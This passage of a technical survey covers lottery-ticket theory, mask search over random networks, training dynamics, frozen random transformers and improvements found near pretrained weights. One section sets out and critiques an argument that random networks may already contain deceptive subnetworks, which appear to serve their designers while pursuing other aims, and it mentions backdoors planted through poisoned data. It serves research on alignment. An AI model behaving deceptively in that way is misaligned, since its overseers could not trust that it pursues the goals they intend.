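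The proof also led to a practical improvement. It scales up the starting values of the query and key matrices, relative to the others, by a factor of n^(1/4). Otsuka and colleagues tried this with edge-popup on random networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model. The factor, about 2.8 here, lowered the masked networks' loss in all three sizes they tested. Smaller and larger factors worked less well. The theorem does not prove that this factor is best, but without the theorem, edge-popup's users had no obvious reason to try it.

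### Weights with limited precision

Computers store weights with limited precision, so both the random weights and the target's weights come from a finite grid. A subset sum can then equal a target weight exactly. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, proved that if the grid has spacing δ and the networks also round their outputs between layers, a random network with 2l layers and a width proportional to d · log(1/δ) contains an exact equivalent of any target on the grid. They proved a matching lower bound for two-layer networks.

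Their proof uses the related problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose sums differ by a given amount. If the whole list adds up to Λ, a subset sums to t exactly when the rest of the list sums to Λ − 2t more than it does. For n random whole numbers up to M, the number of solutions changes abruptly at n = log₂ M, from usually none for shorter lists to usually a great many for longer ones. This again follows from counting, because the 2ⁿ subsets have to cover a range of sums that grows with M.

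A weakness of this result is that its limit on the probability of failure falls only as n^(−1/7). Making it ten times smaller takes a list ten million times as long. Kumar and colleagues improved this to an exponential decrease. If a sum of whole numbers up to M may miss its target by at most Δ, they need a list whose length is proportional to

log((M + 1)/(Δ + 1))

Setting Δ to 0 gives the exact case. As the grid becomes finer with Δ/M fixed at ε, the formula approaches log(1/ε), Lueker's result for continuous numbers.

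Diffenderfer and Kailkhura proved in 2021 that subnetworks of a random network can approximate a target with continuous weights even when the random weights take only two values. In 2022, Sreenivasan and colleagues showed that the random network needs to be larger than the target by only a few logarithmic factors. These results fit the experiments in which masks worked well on weights of equal magnitude.

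### Limits of the existence theorems

All these theorems show that a random network contains a copy of a target network. They therefore guarantee a subnetwork that classifies digits well only if some smaller network can do the same. Kumar and colleagues call the target "merely a proof artifact", because nobody knows it in advance. The random network also contains copies of every bad network of the same shape, including those that get nearly every digit wrong, so the theorems cannot explain why a mask chosen on training images also works on new ones.

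Finding the mask is manageable if the target is given. Each weight requires a search through about 20 numbers, as in the MNIST test, and with hyperbolic weights a simple rule is enough. Finding the mask from examples alone is harder. Malach and colleagues point out that a fast method for finding the best mask in a random three-layer network would also find a network about as good as the best two-layer one. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do that for all possible data.

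This result covers only the worst case, and it applies to training the weights as well. Gradient descent often works anyway, so the result does not show that masks are harder to find than trained weights. Orseau and colleagues write that "pruning is as hard as learning" for networks with only binary values.

Existing search methods may still miss good masks. Natale and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted sparse subnetworks in large random networks and then tried to recover them. The results suggest that such subnetworks usually exist for common tasks but that the search algorithms fail to find them. Pensia and colleagues applied edge-popup to random networks with about the same number of weights but different layouts. Accuracy depended on the layout, even though the networks should have been able to approximate a target about equally well, which also suggests that the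 search misses good masks.

The theorems also do not imply that the random weights contain information about the task. A set of brass weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams can balance any object that weighs a whole number of grams up to 15. We learn the object's weight from which pieces are on the scale, not from the set itself. The random weights in a large network are like a less orderly set of brass weights, and the mask records which ones to use.

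A mask takes more bits to record than the weights it replaces. In the MNIST test, choosing which of 21 random numbers to keep takes 21 bits per weight, while writing down a weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about seven. The choice of connections holds all the information that training would have put into the values of the weights, and the search has to get that information from the training examples.

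## Whether ordinary training selects from the random start or builds something new

Ordinary training and the search for a mask both learn from examples. There are two views of what ordinary training does to the random weights. The selection view is that it mainly finds parts of the random network that are already somewhat useful, strengthens them and weakens the rest. The construction view is that it creates features (patterns that neurons respond to) that the random network did not have.

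Frankle and Carbin's "untested conjecture" belongs to the selection view. The forum post *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggests that the idea could explain other puzzles of deep learning, such as sudden changes in what a network can do. Gan and Isola (2026) are closer to the construction view in *Neural Thickets*, where they argue that good solutions are so rare near untrained weights that reaching one takes a long, structured search such as gradient descent. John Wentworth (2021) rejected the strongest form of the selection view in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* but proposed a different one.

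### Already working, or within reach

Wentworth began with Daniel Kokotajlo's summary of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and training reinforces it while damping the others. This claim goes well beyond what Frankle and Carbin tested. As one reply to Wentworth pointed out, their experiments show that a subnetwork trains well in isolation, but not that SGD finds the same subnetwork when it trains the whole network.

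Wentworth doubted that a random network contains a circuit that recognises dogs. Ordinary training could pick one out only if some neuron already responded to dogs, and there are far too many possible functions for a network to have a neuron for each. Very simple features, such as edges, are more likely to be there from the start.

In other replies, commenters objected that masks can turn random networks into fairly good classifiers, and that the random network doesn't have to be enormous for this to work. Wentworth answered that a mask changes what the neurons compute. Until the mask removes the other connections, the neurons in the chosen subnetwork may have no useful relation to dogs, in which case nothing would make SGD strengthen them.

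The neuron with weights (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2) shows how masking differs from ordinary training. On the input (1, 3, 2, 0), its weighted sum is −0.4, so the ReLU outputs 0. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) removes the two negative weights and raises the output to 0.8. SGD would not change any of the weights on this input, because the gradient of a ReLU is zero when its weighted sum is negative. A network can therefore contain a good subnetwork even where the gradient gives ordinary training no information about it.

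One comment in the discussion extends this argument with a hypothetical network that has several connections between every pair of neurons, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask could turn this network into almost any circuit, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful.

A more effective objection was that Wentworth set the standard too high by requiring a single neuron to detect dogs. If some weighted sum of the existing neurons detects dogs, gradient descent can easily find that sum, even when no single neuron detects dogs. Wentworth accepted that the right standard might lie somewhere between a single neuron and an arbitrary mask, and proposed counting only what small changes to all the weights can reach.

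### Training as a small change to every weight

If a network's weights change only slightly, its output changes almost in proportion. For an input x, starting weights θ₀ and a change Δθ,

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x, θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The functions on the right-hand side, for all possible values of Δθ, make up what Wentworth calls the parameter tangent space. The random start determines this set, and training picks a member that fits the data. On this account the tickets are these functions, not subnetworks.

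Wentworth based the proposal on research into very wide networks, whose weights may move so little in training that the network behaves almost linearly. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the other regime, feature learning, training changes which patterns the neurons respond to.

A small calculation shows how the same task can fall into either regime. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons with no activation function. Each multiplies the input by a weight w and passes the result on through a weight a. All the weights start at 1 or −1, and w and a have the same sign in exactly half of the neurons, so the contributions cancel. Training in very small steps has to raise the output for an input of 1 from 0 to 2. The result depends on the fixed factor that scales the sum of the neurons' contributions:

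| Factor applied to the sum | Size of weights in neurons with matching signs | Size of weights in neurons with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1 → 1.01 | 1 → 0.99 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 → 2.06 | 1 → 0.49 |

With the larger factor, a 1% change in every weight is enough, because 10,000 small changes add up, and no neuron matters much more than another at the end. With the smaller factor, the weights of half the neurons double and those of the other half shrink by about half, which looks much more like selection. The random start and the task are the same in both cases, so neither is enough by itself to predict how much training will change the neurons.

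#### Whether real networks stay near their start

Wentworth's account depends on real networks behaving like the first row. One reader, commenting on the later survey *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, doubted that recent language models do. Ding's measurements of Pythia support this doubt, since its weight matrices typically moved by at least their initial norm.

Large movements do not quite settle the matter, since weights can move far in directions that hardly affect the output. The stability experiments of Frankle and colleagues test the linear picture more directly. If a network stayed in the tangent space, mixing the weights of two trained copies would mix their outputs in the same proportion, and the mixture would correctly classify every image that both copies got right. For ResNet-20, with an error of about 8.3% per copy, no mixture could have an error above 16.6%. But when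 the copies had separated at the random start, the mixture's error rose to the level of guessing.

ResNet-20 therefore did not train in the tangent space of its starting weights. The barrier disappeared when the copies separated at step 2,000 or later, so a linear approximation might describe the rest of training better, though the absence of a barrier doesn't prove it. Wentworth was also cautious about the proposal, saying he was "not confident enough to bet against someone" likely to understand the subject.

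One reply suggested testing this by finding the best function in the tangent space of a random network and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. Wentworth thought existing work on wide networks had more or less done this. But similar scores would not prove that the two methods learn in the same way.

### A race between neurons

Training can both select from the random start and build something new. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) studied how this happens in two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

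Early in training, each neuron's incoming weight vector turns towards a target direction. If the neuron's output favours the first class, this direction is roughly the sum of the first-class examples that activate the neuron minus the sum of the second-class examples that do. As the neuron gets closer to its target, its weights grow faster. If A is the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors, then before the loss drops,

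A(t) ∝ e^(r · cos δ · t)

where δ is the angle between the neuron and its target, t is time and r is a rate that neurons with the same target share. Suppose two such neurons have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. By the time A has grown a hundredfold for the first, it has grown only about thirteenfold for the second. The leading neurons then reduce the error, which weakens the gradients for all the others, so the slower ones rarely catch up.

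The random start influences which neurons win, which fits the selection view. But the target directions come from the training examples, and the neurons turn towards them, so training also builds something new. A neuron can win without detecting the right pattern at the start, as long as it starts closer to that pattern than the other neurons do.

Pinson tested this on a network with 250 hidden neurons, trained on small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With 200 images and very small starting weights, the neurons' initial angles predicted fairly well which neurons would end up with the largest weights. So many neurons had converged on the same directions that Pinson could merge the 250 into 150 while raising the loss by only 0.1%.

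When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the neurons aligned less, and merging them did affect the loss. Growth was even less clearly exponential with 2,000 images, though the angles remained predictive. Pinson calls 0.01 a conventional value, but the He rule gives 0.044 for 1,024 inputs. In a separate experiment, larger starting weights made neurons turn less, so the race may be weaker in a network with ordinary starting values. It is also unclear how well the theory applies to deep networks, where the inputs to later layers change during training.

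A network may also move from lazy training to feature learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar list this shift among the proposed explanations for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later. They caution that grokking usually appears only on small, artificial datasets. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the starting weights, which fits Pinson's finding that large starting weights hold back feature learning.

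### Could unwanted behaviour be present from the start?

If the selection view is right and training only picks out what a random network already contains, the network might contain harmful behaviour before training begins. This is a worry for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because avoiding training that teaches such behaviour would then not be enough to prevent it.

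*Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* summarises a version of this argument by Abram Demski. Because backdoors can be trained into networks, Demski thinks random networks may contain deceptive subnetworks, which appear to do what the network's designers want while pursuing something else. Such a subnetwork could do well in training, so training might keep it.

A stronger version in the post's discussion is based on Wentworth's tangent space. In this version, training discards every candidate that fits the data imperfectly and chooses at random among the rest. If more of the remaining candidates are deceptive than well-behaved, the result will probably be deceptive.

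The argument's weak premise is that the deceptive candidates are more numerous. The commenter who makes the argument gives no reason to expect this, and someone asks for one in a reply. Even if the premise were true, it would not be enough to support the conclusion, because SGD might reach some candidates far more easily than others. Pinson's neurons, for example, do not all have the same chance of winning. The backdoor evidence is also weak, because poisoned training examples may create the harmful behaviour rather than find it in the random weights.

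Another reply objected that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, if we interpret the rock as a mixture of enough computations. The theorems on strong lottery tickets similarly guarantee copies of harmful networks as well as useful ones. We can infer almost nothing about the trained network from the presence of harmful copies unless ordinary training tends to reach them.

### Transformers with frozen random layers

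Random networks can also learn without changing most of their connections. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of small transformers at their random values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn symbols and their positions into lists of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the network's final list into a prediction.

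The table shows the median accuracy, in per cent, over ten random starts. All the networks have two layers, and the width is the length of the list that represents each symbol.

| Task | Only embeddings and unembedding trained, width 1,024 | Only embeddings and unembedding trained, width 16 | All weights trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
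| Recall the value that followed a given marker | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Check whether parentheses balance | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The parentheses task uses only four symbols. The network still solved it when the position embeddings stayed random too, which left about 8,200 trainable parameters and some 25 million frozen ones.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers already implement these tasks and that training finds an input encoding that uses those layers. The trained embeddings confine the computation to a small set of directions, each spread across many neurons. In the remainder task, the ten most important directions accounted for 64% of the variation in the first layer's output, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%.

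This supports the selection view only partly, because the encoding can contribute much of the solution. In the remainder task, training, not the random layers, arranged the numbers' embeddings in circles, which suits arithmetic that wraps around after 198.

The method also did much worse when the network had to store many facts. A network of width 128 memorised 4.5% of a table assigning random values to pairs of numbers, compared with 80.5% for one with all its weights trained. It also stored less per trainable parameter, at 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64 (a perplexity of about 14), about the same as a fully trained one of width 32. The best fully trained networks reached 1.35 (a perplexity of about four). The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

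Another way to use a random transformer is to change only its prompt, the text or data it receives before the question. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with random weights reproduce a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This estimator predicts an unknown value from a weighted average of known examples, giving more weight to those most like the new case. The random attention layers combine the information supplied by the prompt.

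Networks with frozen random weights can compute useful things when we change the embeddings, the prompt, a mask, the signs, the order of the weights or just the batch-normalisation settings. These methods cannot all describe what ordinary training does, so one method's success is weak evidence that training works that way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually improves the mechanisms they found in random transformers or develops entirely different ones.

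### Testing circuits against a random network

The same problem affects interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks work. One method freezes a trained network and searches for a mask that leaves a subnetwork able to do one part of the task. If the search succeeds, training may have built a separate circuit for that part, or the search may have created the circuit by choosing which connections to remove. The second explanation is possible because edge-popup can find useful subnetworks in networks that have never been trained.

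In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used two safeguards against this. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images or sentences. In one task, three images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, while the fourth did not. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or only the combination.

After training, the researchers searched for a mask that selected weights able to detect "inside" but not "touching". They then removed those weights from the full network. If the network had a separate circuit for "inside", the remaining weights should still detect "touching" well but do badly on "inside". This tests whether the trained network uses the circuit, which finding such a mask cannot show on its own.

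The second safeguard was to repeat the analysis on randomly initialised networks. Three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from those for a random network, so they provided no good evidence of circuits that training had built, although the masks seemed to work. These were the results for "inside" and "touching" in this task and for counting shapes in a task that combined number and touching. The other three did differ, as did all the results for BERT-Small, a language model that had to check whether words agreed in number.

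The method is also biased towards finding distinct circuits, which makes the random control important. Lepori and colleagues chose the settings for each mask partly by how much more removing the subnetwork affected one ability than the other. They used separate validation examples for this choice, but that does not remove the bias. A fair control needs the same search over settings, or the trained network will have had more chances to produce a positive result.

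Looking directly at the weights has a different weakness because a circuit can depend on trained inputs as much as on the connections that process them. Zhong and Andreas found that their random transformers could look up earlier symbols with attention patterns much like those of fully trained models. The attention weights were still random, so inspecting them without the trained embeddings would not have revealed what the network did.

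### Useful solutions around pretrained weights

Random changes work much better after a large model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a broad collection of data. Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and measured how often it improved performance on a task. A greater share of the noisy copies improved in the larger models. Gan and Isola use the word "thicket" for the region around a large model's weights, where improvements are more common, and compare finding one around a small model to looking for a needle in a haystack.

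The improved copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola compared 500 random changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and found that the changes that helped most with one task often made the model worse at others. Because different copies had different strengths, they combined them in a method called RandOpt, which tests thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 or so and chooses each answer by a vote among those copies.

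RandOpt mostly matched or beat established methods of further training on models with up to 8 billion weights, with the same amount of training computation. Some of this advantage came from voting, since two of the rival methods normally gave only one answer. Adding voting to the rival methods improved them too. In one test on school mathematics problems, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by correcting the format of answers and 12.3 points by solving problems that the original model had got wrong, so the thickets include better ways of finding answers as well as new ways of presenting them.

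When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to random weights, without pretraining, its accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. It also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. Both a large model and good pretraining seem necessary.

A smaller experiment suggests why. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then tested random changes to its weights on a straight line:

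- Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the shape of its predictions, and none came close to the line.
- After pretraining on waves, lines, steps and other curves, the changed copies continued the line in many different ways, and some fitted it well.
- After pretraining only on lines, the original network was already nearly perfect, so random changes could not help much.

Pretraining on varied data had already given the network several kinds of behaviour that small random changes could bring out. The same may be true of the language models that Adewuyi and colleagues improved by training a random 1% of the weights.

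Gan and Isola found experts close to the pretrained weights, which in Pythia were far from their initial values. The density of these experts is therefore little evidence of how many useful networks surround a random start. Gan and Isola regard their results as compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis, but as evidence that the situation after pretraining is very different. Adapting a large model to a new task may largely select among existing abilities, even if pretraining had to build those abilities first.
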